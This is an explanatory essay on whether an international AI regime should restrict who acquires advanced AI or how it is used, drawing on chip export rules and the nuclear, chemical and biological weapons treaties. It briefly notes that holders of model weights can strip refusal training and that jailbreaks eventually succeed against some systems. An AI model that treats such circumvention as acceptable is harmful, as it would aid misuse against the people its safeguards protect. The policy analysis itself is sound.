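# Should an international AI regime limit who acquires advanced AI, or how it is used?

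## What is the choice between limiting acquisition and limiting use?

An international regime is a set of rules and institutions that states use to manage issues that cross their borders, such as civil aviation and nuclear materials. People who want one for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what it should limit. Some would limit who gets the technology by having governments track the chips that AI runs on, license their sale and keep the most dangerous systems from spreading. Others would set rules for what people do with the technology, because they think that it will spread anyway or that most of its spread does good.

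In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to limit acquisition by treating advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the comparison, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. It considers bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization better models because they coordinate the safe use of something that many states already have. States have tried both kinds of rule on weapons. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), the atomic bomb led states, from 1945, to regulate the spread of technologies in peacetime as well as their use in war.

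An electricity company in Brazil could use an AI model that excels at finding software flaws to repair the programs that control its substations. A ransomware gang could use the same model to find flaws in those programs and break in. Their actions would be the same until the company wrote a repair or the gang launched an attack. A regime that limits acquisition has to decide who may have such a model before anyone knows what they will do with it, while one that limits use has to wait to see what they do, or at least tell the company and the gang apart.

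### How a state comes to have an AI capability

Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. This gradually sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Training takes far more computing power, known as compute, than running the finished model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, put the cost of computing for many frontier applications at around 100 million dollars and the cost of a single use of a model at as little as a few cents. They point out that many more actors could therefore operate a powerful system than could build one.

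Suppose that the Brazilian government wants the flaw-finding model. It could train its own, but it would have to buy chips from a supply chain that depends on a few companies. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, NVIDIA dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines from a single firm, ASML. Chips are also physical goods, so customs officers can stop a shipment. But the chips that would train a flaw-finder would train a medical model equally well, so a rule limiting who can buy them affects every use at once.

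Brazil could instead obtain the weights of a model that someone else trained, through a licence, theft or a leak. Weights are a file, so someone can copy them without removing the original. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the Centre for Future Generations. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards, including any training to refuse requests for help with a break-in.

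Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model, so Brazil would need no one's permission, and the developer would have no list of recipients and could not recall the copies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that most of China's leading AI companies release models this way. Users of frontier US models instead access them through a service and never receive the weights.

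Other developers can still copy some of a model's abilities when it is offered only as a service. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate its answers. Stanford researchers did this in March 2023 for under 600 dollars, training LLaMA further on text from an OpenAI model and calling the result Alpaca. They soon took it offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on the web, CFG reports. The researchers did not need OpenAI's weights, only ordinary text of the kind that the service sells to every customer.

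Finally, Brazil could rent access to a model, usually through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Letting people use a model this way without giving them the weights is called structured access. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) cites a comparison to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building but not others. The customer can use the model for as long as the provider allows it.

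A customer can also rent the chips and run its own model on them. Until recently the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports, advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere abroad will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule counts more than 12 million units on the bureau's scale of chip performance as large. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

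"Acquiring" advanced AI can mean owning hardware, holding a model file, imitating a model's behaviour or having an account, and writers differ on which of these count. CFG defines proliferation as the rapid spread of advanced models through free access, leaks or theft, which leaves out buying chips. US chip rules focus on hardware and do not cover most software. A claim that non-proliferation works or fails for AI may therefore be true of only some kinds of acquisition.

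### Acquisition control, use control and equitable access

An acquisition control limits who may obtain a technology, or the inputs for making it, whatever they intend to do with it. Under the November rule, for example, suppliers need a licence to send listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale notes that this requirement applies "based on their destination and regardless of their use". Non-proliferation is acquisition control that aims to stop a capability from spreading beyond those who already have it.

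A use control leaves possession lawful but prohibits particular uses or sets conditions on them. Equitable access means that all states have a fair opportunity to use AI, benefit from it and help govern it, though proposals differ on what those who have advanced AI must share. People often pair the two, and they are compatible, but one does not imply the other. For example, a treaty could outlaw AI-assisted attacks on power grids without helping a poor country defend its own grid.

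Real rules combine limits on acquisition with limits on use. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau and began reviewing applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register text cap shipments at half the volume that goes to US customers and require the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users. The November rule limits acquisition but makes an exception based on use, exempting data centres that supply computing power only for systems that recommend products or content to shoppers and readers.

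### Denying states and denying criminals

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "proliferation" for two different fears. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both: that rogue or incautious actors might cause a pandemic or a major cyberattack, and that foreign adversaries might erode the lead of US companies. A rule that stops a gang from extorting a hospital may do little to stop a government from overtaking a rival, and vice versa.

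Hendrycks and his co-authors propose deterrence for rival great powers and non-proliferation for terrorists and other rogue actors. Deterrence would include the threat of sabotage against any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI. They do not try to secure AI companies' secrets against a superpower, arguing that this could take years and would drive out the foreign researchers on whom US companies depend. They worry about a rival state stealing dangerous model weights, but think that publishing those weights may be far worse, because every terrorist group would then have them too.

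In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that separation but disputes the remedy. She writes that export controls on chips can reduce the number of players able to assemble the hundreds of thousands of leading chips that a frontier model may need, but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. This is because a state racing for the lead wants the most advanced model, while a criminal needs only a fixed level of capability, such as enough to find one exploitable flaw in a power grid's software, regardless of whether a better model exists.

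The politics also differ. Washington and Beijing will not agree on which of them should have the best chips, but neither gains if an extortion gang gets the model that finds software flaws. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of an unofficial dialogue between US and Chinese experts examine whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a precedent from after the Soviet collapse, when the United States, to protect itself, helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons. Still, rival states and criminals cannot be wholly separated as targets, because a gang operates from some state's territory and a government that acquires the model may guard it badly. An agreement to keep a capability from criminals therefore depends on what every state that holds it does at home.

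### Five rules for a model that finds software flaws

The table sets out what each of five rules would do if it stood alone.

| Rule | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licence | Running models on chips already in the country; using a foreign service | Importing listed chips without approval, even to repair software |
| Limit on weights | Buying chips; using the model as a service | Publishing the weights, or sending them abroad without approval |
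| Vetted service | Searching for flaws in systems for which the customer is responsible | Use by anyone who fails the checks; holding a copy |
| Ban on attacks | Owning, training and copying the model; looking for flaws | Breaking into other people's systems |
| Guarantee of defensive access | Use of the model by any defender who qualifies | Refusing that defender without good cause |

The chip licence most affects those who want to build models. A Brazilian laboratory that hoped to train a flaw-finding model on imported chips would have to wait for a US decision, though a data centre in Brazil with a US parent company can receive the chips without that licence if the supplier reports monthly. The licence may not affect the electricity company if it can buy the service from abroad. It also may not affect the gang, which can run somebody else's model on a handful of chips.

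A draft rule that China's Ministry of Commerce published in October 2026 would require a licence to export the weights and core code of any model that meets one of three thresholds: 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), or a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations. A small model built to find software flaws might fall below both size thresholds and still need a licence, because ChinaTalk reads the third threshold as covering a top-ten place on a single narrow skill. The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, so a gang that downloaded a model last year would keep it.

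A vetted service comes closest to distinguishing the company from the gang. The provider can check who its customers are, train the model to refuse requests for attacks, and filter both questions and answers. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts to circumvent them before one succeeded. How well the service distinguishes between customers depends on who vets them and by what test. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for any foreign national in or outside the country. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the government let some "trusted" US firms have Mythos two weeks later, and Harris and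 Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, date the end of the controls to 30 June. A service that vets by nationality works as an acquisition control, even though nobody acquires the model's weights.

The ban on attacks is the purest use control of the five. The chemical and biological weapons treaties similarly define what they prohibit by its purpose, under a rule called the general-purpose criterion. Under a ban on attacks, the electricity company, the laboratory and a curious student may all own the flaw-finder, and the gang may own it too until it breaks in. Enforcing the ban requires an investigator who can establish who carried out an attack, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace.

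Unlike the other rules, which bind the user, a guarantee of defensive access binds the supplier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible international partnership whose models would, among other things, fix security flaws in critical infrastructure. It also warns that a system good enough to protect against dangerous AI will probably derive from a highly capable general-purpose model, which would be exceptionally dangerous if misused. Flaws can also be hard to repair once found. Substations cannot always stop for an update, and some run programs whose makers have gone out of business. A guarantee that covers only the model, with no engineers or money for repairs, could leave an electricity company with a long list of flaws it cannot fix.

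### Positions between the two ends

Few proposals limit only acquisition or only use. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they act: the development of a technology, its proliferation, or its deployment. Acting early gives more chances to prevent a problem and involves fewer actors, since fewer can build the technology than operate it, but it also restricts more beneficial uses. Those who fear AI most tend to favor early intervention, while those who give more weight to its benefits prefer to wait until deployment. Emery-Xu and colleagues' own proposal, NPT+, combines non-proliferation with norms for how those who hold the technology use it.

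Other proposals make acquisition conditional. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose certifying jurisdictions that meet minimum safety standards and allowing states to withhold specialised hardware from those that do not. Brazil could obtain the chips once it showed that it adequately regulates AI developers on its territory. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for "equitable and controllable access" to computing power, data, algorithms and chips, but these two aims conflict unless someone specifies who controls access. Toner opposes indefinite denial but supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability while defenders prepare.

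Someone can also support wide access without supporting open weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises API access with light monitoring for misuse as a way to spread the benefits without the risks of proliferation. A person could hold that every electricity company in the world should be able to use the flaw-finder, yet oppose publishing its weights. But this would limit what customers can do with the model. Ho and colleagues observe that companies may restrict access to their models to prevent imitation, and that the restrictions can rule out socially valuable uses. For example, a Brazilian company with unusual substation equipment might need to retrain the model on its own systems, which API access would not allow.

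## What do the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties restrict, and what do they promise?

Proposals to treat AI chips like enriched uranium borrow from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Proposals to prohibit harmful uses have precedents in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. All three treaties mix the two approaches. Each forbids most or all of its members to have a weapon, but also promises them technology for peaceful purposes that could be used to make that weapon.

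### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, namely the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and testing a bomb later does not change its status.

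Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. This is strict acquisition control, since a non-nuclear member such as Japan may not have a bomb for any purpose, even to deter a neighbour that has one. The treaty does not ban the use of nuclear weapons.

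Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from civilian work to weapons. The safeguards cover all such material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, whether imported or produced domestically. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards themselves, but no member may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply.

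Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help should do so, with particular regard to developing countries. The NPT therefore bars most states from acquiring weapons but allows them civilian nuclear technology. Brazil, which joined in 1998, may not build a bomb, but it lawfully runs power reactors and enriches uranium under inspection. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for bombs.

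In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The same explosives could be used as weapons, so the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not let every state own them. Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states instead promised to provide the benefits of peaceful explosions to all other states without handing over the explosives, at a price that excluded research and development costs. Interest in nuclear digging faded, and nobody ever used the article.

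Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets and provides for no inspections. Non-nuclear-weapon states must therefore give up nuclear weapons at once and let the IAEA check, while the five nuclear-weapon states only have to negotiate disarmament. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a conference would decide its future. In 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear-weapon states could no longer make renewal conditional on progress towards disarmament.

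Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Critics warn that a state could use Article IV, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, to build enrichment plants under inspection and then withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though it had relied more on a reactor it built in secret than on civilian help.

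### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member. Under Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each member undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. The convention's drafters had to account for an industry that routinely makes poisons for civilian use, a problem the NPT's drafters mostly did not have. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but the German army also released it on Allied trenches at Ypres in 1915.

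They solved it with the general-purpose criterion. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes are:

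- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

The definition tests both the holder's intention and the types and quantities held. Inspectors cannot observe intention, but they can at least compare the types and quantities with the holder's explanation. A waterworks could explain several tonnes of chlorine much more easily than an artillery depot could.

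The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter than a control on use, because a state that stores nerve agent for a future war has already broken it, even if the state never uses the agent. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came closer to a pure use control. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, it prohibited only the use of biological weapons, and the same was true for chemical weapons. States could still make and store both.

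The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), says the drafters chose the chemicals by toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial value. The schedules guide inspectors on where to look, but the convention's ban also covers chemicals that aren't on them. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was on none of the schedules at the time. It was still a chemical weapon, because nobody had a permitted purpose for it. Members added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year.

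The convention does limit the capacity to make chemicals that have almost no peaceful use. Under Article II, equipment for making a Schedule 1 chemical (the group with the fewest civilian uses) generally counts as a chemical weapons production facility if anyone designed, built or used it for that purpose after 1945. So does equipment that can make more than a tonne a year of any other chemical whose only use is as a weapon. There are exceptions for small plants and for unavoidable by-products that make up no more than 3 per cent of the total. Owners of production facilities must destroy them or, with permission, convert them to peaceful work.

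The OPCW inspects extensively. Its staff check the destruction of declared weapons and visit plants that handle scheduled chemicals, and they can also visit plants that make many unscheduled organic chemicals. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* also describes challenge inspections, in which one member can have inspectors sent to any place on another's territory. Members pay for destroying their own weapons and for its verification, and they had ten years to finish, with one possible extension. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because the accuser would have to reveal its intelligence and risk the inspectors finding nothing.

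A purpose-based rule can leave a state with the means to break it, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The convention had never required Syria to surrender its chlorine, which has ordinary uses, though inspectors could establish the breach afterwards.

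In return for accepting these obligations, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention get the right under Article XI to make, trade and use chemicals (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*). They must facilitate the fullest possible exchange for permitted purposes. They also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. Article IV of the NPT has no equally explicit clause about trade barriers.

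### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention used a similar criterion two decades earlier. In Article I, as given in NTI's *BTWC Text* (1972), members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine. Members also renounce weapons for delivering germs or toxins. Article III prohibits them from helping anyone get biological weapons, and in Article X they promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, including preventing disease.

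The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no agency to inspect them. In Article V, members promise to consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, a member that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But any of the council's five permanent members, which once included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme during the 1970s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of vaccines and other medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials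 blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues reached the city only in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and animals had died further along the same line.

The United States had asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, without success. The outside world learned the extent of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

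The Soviet case is strong evidence that a state can violate a purpose-based ban on a large scale for years if nobody has the right to inspect it. It is weaker evidence that inspection would have stopped the programme. American and British experts did visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, by special arrangement. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and left suspicious, while their hosts insisted the work was defensive. Inspectors can also infer less from a stock of anthrax than from a stock of nerve agent, because a small, legitimate sample of anthrax can grow into a large quantity within days. Inspectors would probably have slowed the programme and made it harder to hide, but they would still have had to argue about its purpose.

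In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. US officials said it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Members have not agreed on a replacement. In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint under Article VI, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed.

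### Supplier groups and the states they exclude

The treaties leave governments considerable freedom to decide what they sell and to whom. Governments that export technology coordinate those decisions in supplier groups. These groups cannot amend a treaty, but they can make it harder for countries to get what it promises.

In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require IAEA safeguards and a commitment to peaceful use before they export. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the United States went further in 1978 and refused nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those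 built without foreign help. The group adopted the same condition in 1992. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had already accepted such safeguards, so the condition mainly affected states outside the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel.

NPT members have also been refused technology, mostly for enrichment and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Miller describes how the United States opposed planned sales of these technologies to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Each buyer said it needed them for its energy programme. In every case the United States at least partly succeeded in preventing the export or tightening the safeguards. Iran was already an NPT member, but its right under Article IV did not oblige any particular country to sell to it.

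The Australia Group is the equivalent for chemistry and biology. A number of Western governments formed it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The group's members license exports of listed chemicals, germs and dual-use equipment, and tell one another when they refuse a sale. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other states outside the group have long argued that this breaks Article XI of the chemical convention and Article X of the biological one, because a treaty member in good standing can still be refused a fermenter or a chemical reactor. The group's members answer that both treaties also forbid them to help anyone make weapons, and that licensing is how they keep that promise. The OPCW calls combining a ban with open trade "a very delicate balancing-act".

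The wording doesn't fully support either side. Article XI rules out only trade restrictions that are incompatible with the convention, and the parties disagree about which ones those are. Refusing a shipment because the buyer seems to be making nerve agent is plainly compatible. A standing policy of refusing to supply a whole country that inspectors have found to be in compliance is harder to defend.

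India's objection to the NPT is more basic. In 1998, after India's second round of nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the treaty divided the world into states that could rely on nuclear weapons for their security and states that could not, and that its indefinite extension in 1995 had made this division permanent. If deterrence worked for the West, he saw no reason why it should not work for India, which had a nuclear-armed China on its border. He had a point about the text, because the treaty classifies states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before a fixed date, and a country cannot change its class through good conduct. But it doesn't follow that more nuclear-armed states would make anyone safer. A state can think the NPT unfair and still prefer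 it to a region in which every neighbour has a bomb, which may be why nearly every country has joined.

India's later treatment strengthened the complaint. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule requiring safeguards on all facilities. India could now buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, an option that non-nuclear-weapon states had given up by joining the treaty. In 2018 India also joined the Australia Group. Iran has been treated very differently, although it is a member of the treaty and claims its rights under Article IV. The state-run newspaper Iran Daily complains in *International agreements as ...* that peaceful programmes in non-nuclear states have met with distrust for decades. There are particular grounds for distrusting Iran, which hid parts of its enrichment programme from the IAEA. Still, both cases suggest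 that suppliers consider which country is asking as well as what the treaty promises.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found very little support for the idea that norms and concern about proliferation explain which countries receive nuclear assistance. He argues that suppliers provide it mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening their allies.

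### Does peaceful nuclear help spread the bomb?

If civilian help makes weapons more likely, Article IV works against Articles I and II. Miller describes three ways civilian help could do this. A civilian programme trains scientists and produces material that a weapons programme needs. It can create an organisation that later lobbies for a bomb. It also gives a government an innocent reason to buy suspicious equipment.

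Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded from a statistical analysis that civilian nuclear cooperation makes a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. This was true even of training nuclear scientists or supplying research and power reactors, not just of sharing the most sensitive technology. In his view no assistance is "proliferation-proof", and suppliers such as the United States should reconsider giving it. Four other scholars replied in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had linked proliferation to a narrower category of assistance, consisting of enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

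Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, which they describe as the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that countries receiving its help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is a difficulty for the NPT, because the IAEA both inspects for diversion of nuclear material to weapons and provides part of the peaceful assistance promised in Article IV.

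Miller reached a different conclusion by studying nuclear energy programmes. He compared how often states with and without these programmes began to pursue nuclear weapons, using data on every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 (about 6,200 observations). The result depends on the definition of an energy programme.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons without one | Yearly chance with one |
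|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

On the broader definition, the chance is more than twice as high with an energy programme, though a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in ten if there were no real difference. But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, using three measures of an energy programme and controlling for industry, income, alliances and rivalries. Energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of pursuing weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level in any of the nine. On the broader definition, with controls for industry and income, an energy programme was associated with 40 per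 cent higher odds, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

He then looked at the 17 weapons programmes that existed after 1954. Of the nine states that had a nuclear energy programme by the end of their weapons effort, four, or 44 per cent, got the bomb (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa). Of the eight without one, three, or 37.5 per cent, did (China, Israel and North Korea). With so few cases, the gap is far too small to mean anything. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, because a foreign consortium briefly began building reactors there, the figures become 50 and 28.5 per cent.

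Miller acknowledges that these numbers are fragile. His yearly rates imply only about 15 decisions to pursue weapons, four of them by countries with a reactor running or under construction. One of the four was Iran, whose only power project had already stopped when its weapons work began. Leaving Iran out of the simplest regression removes most of the evidence for a link. With so few events, the test could miss a moderate effect. Miller therefore has good evidence that power stations are not a main cause of proliferation, but much weaker evidence that they have no effect.

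Much of the conflict between Miller and Fuhrmann arises because Miller counts energy programmes and Fuhrmann counts agreements. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which Miller lists as having pursued weapons without an energy programme. These five countries are evidence against a link between power stations and weapons, but they can support a link between agreements and weapons if they signed before they began pursuing weapons. Both findings could be right, because a government that acquires training, research reactors and foreign contacts gains knowledge without becoming dependent on anyone, whereas one whose cities run on imported reactor fuel has a lot to lose from sanctions.

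That dependence is part of Miller's explanation. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Energy programmes also attract attention from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq's chances of getting a weapon depended on obtaining a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was already working on enrichment in secret, and it came within a few years of building a basic weapon.

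Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation can hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which considered building a bomb and received substantial foreign help but never built one. This is a counterexample to the assumption that help always adds capacity, though one case isn't enough to establish how often help reduces it. Kaplow found that the factors that predict proliferation have changed over time, so patterns from the 1960s may be a poor guide to the present.

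This evidence does not support sharing nuclear technology without conditions. Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons largely to policies that governments adopted because they feared the link would be strong. His data come from a world with safeguards and threats of sanctions, so they cannot show what would have happened without them.

### What each treaty depended on

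The NPT depended on nuclear material being hard to produce. A nuclear explosive requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and for decades few countries could make either. Inspectors could count the material, and suppliers could withhold the equipment. The treaty also depended on the United States and the Soviet Union wanting the same thing, which they did. Both used fuel supplies to keep some control over other countries' programmes. Enriched uranium has since become easier to produce. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest technical skills could build its own gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and run them with little chance of detection. Most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves did so without anyone noticing.

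The chemical convention depended on quantity being a meaningful thing to check. Military-scale weapons take tonnes of material, and inspectors can compare a plant's equipment and records with its owner's account. The convention also needed chemical companies to let inspectors in and armies to decide that they could do without chemical weapons. By the 1990s the largest holders, the United States and Russia, were willing to destroy their stocks.

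Compliance with the biological convention was much harder to check, because the quantities were small and the same equipment could make vaccines. The convention relied on governments deciding for themselves that biological weapons were not worth having. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because officials doubted its military value and did not want poorer countries to copy it. Soviet leaders decided that the weapons were worth having, and other members had no agreed way to find out.

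## Why prevent states from acquiring advanced AI?

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years, partly because its laboratories already had the germs, equipment and trained staff. Supporters of limiting who acquires advanced AI fear a similar failure, in which a government or gang obtains a dangerous model and then ignores the rules about its use. They argue that some AI capabilities could cause mass harm for which nobody has an adequate defence, and that every additional holder brings another chance of misuse, theft or accident. Nobody can take back model weights once they have spread, and punishment after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent the harm. Governments can still deny others the technology if they act early, because few companies make the chips needed for advanced AI.

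### Why a ban on misuse may not be enough

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and many chemicals the software predicted to be far more toxic. The researchers did not make these chemicals, and a group that wanted to use one would still have to produce, store and release it.

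*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise but killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI could guide such a group step by step through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and dispersing it. Unlike sarin, a pathogen reproduces, so a small release could spread around the world before anyone developed a vaccine.

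Hendrycks and his co-authors would spread dual-use technologies widely if they favour defence, and limit those that both favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. Where a technology favours attack but the harm would stay local, they call the choice debatable. This rule can be hard to apply, as with the flaw-finding model. The makers of a web browser can repair a flaw and update millions of computers within days, so the model may help them more than it helps attackers. But flaws in a substation that runs on abandoned software may go unrepaired for years. Hendrycks and his co-authors judge that attackers have the advantage in infrastructure and biology, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise describes biological weapons as much easier to make than to defend against. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the balance could shift as defenders get better tools.

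The number of holders matters because any of them could misuse the model, lose it to a thief or cause an accident. If, for illustration, each holder independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 2 per cent with two holders, nearly 10 per cent with ten and about 40 per cent with fifty. In practice, a country with excellent security would add less risk than one whose officials sell secrets. But a thief can choose the least secure holder, so good security in most countries does not protect a model that they all hold.

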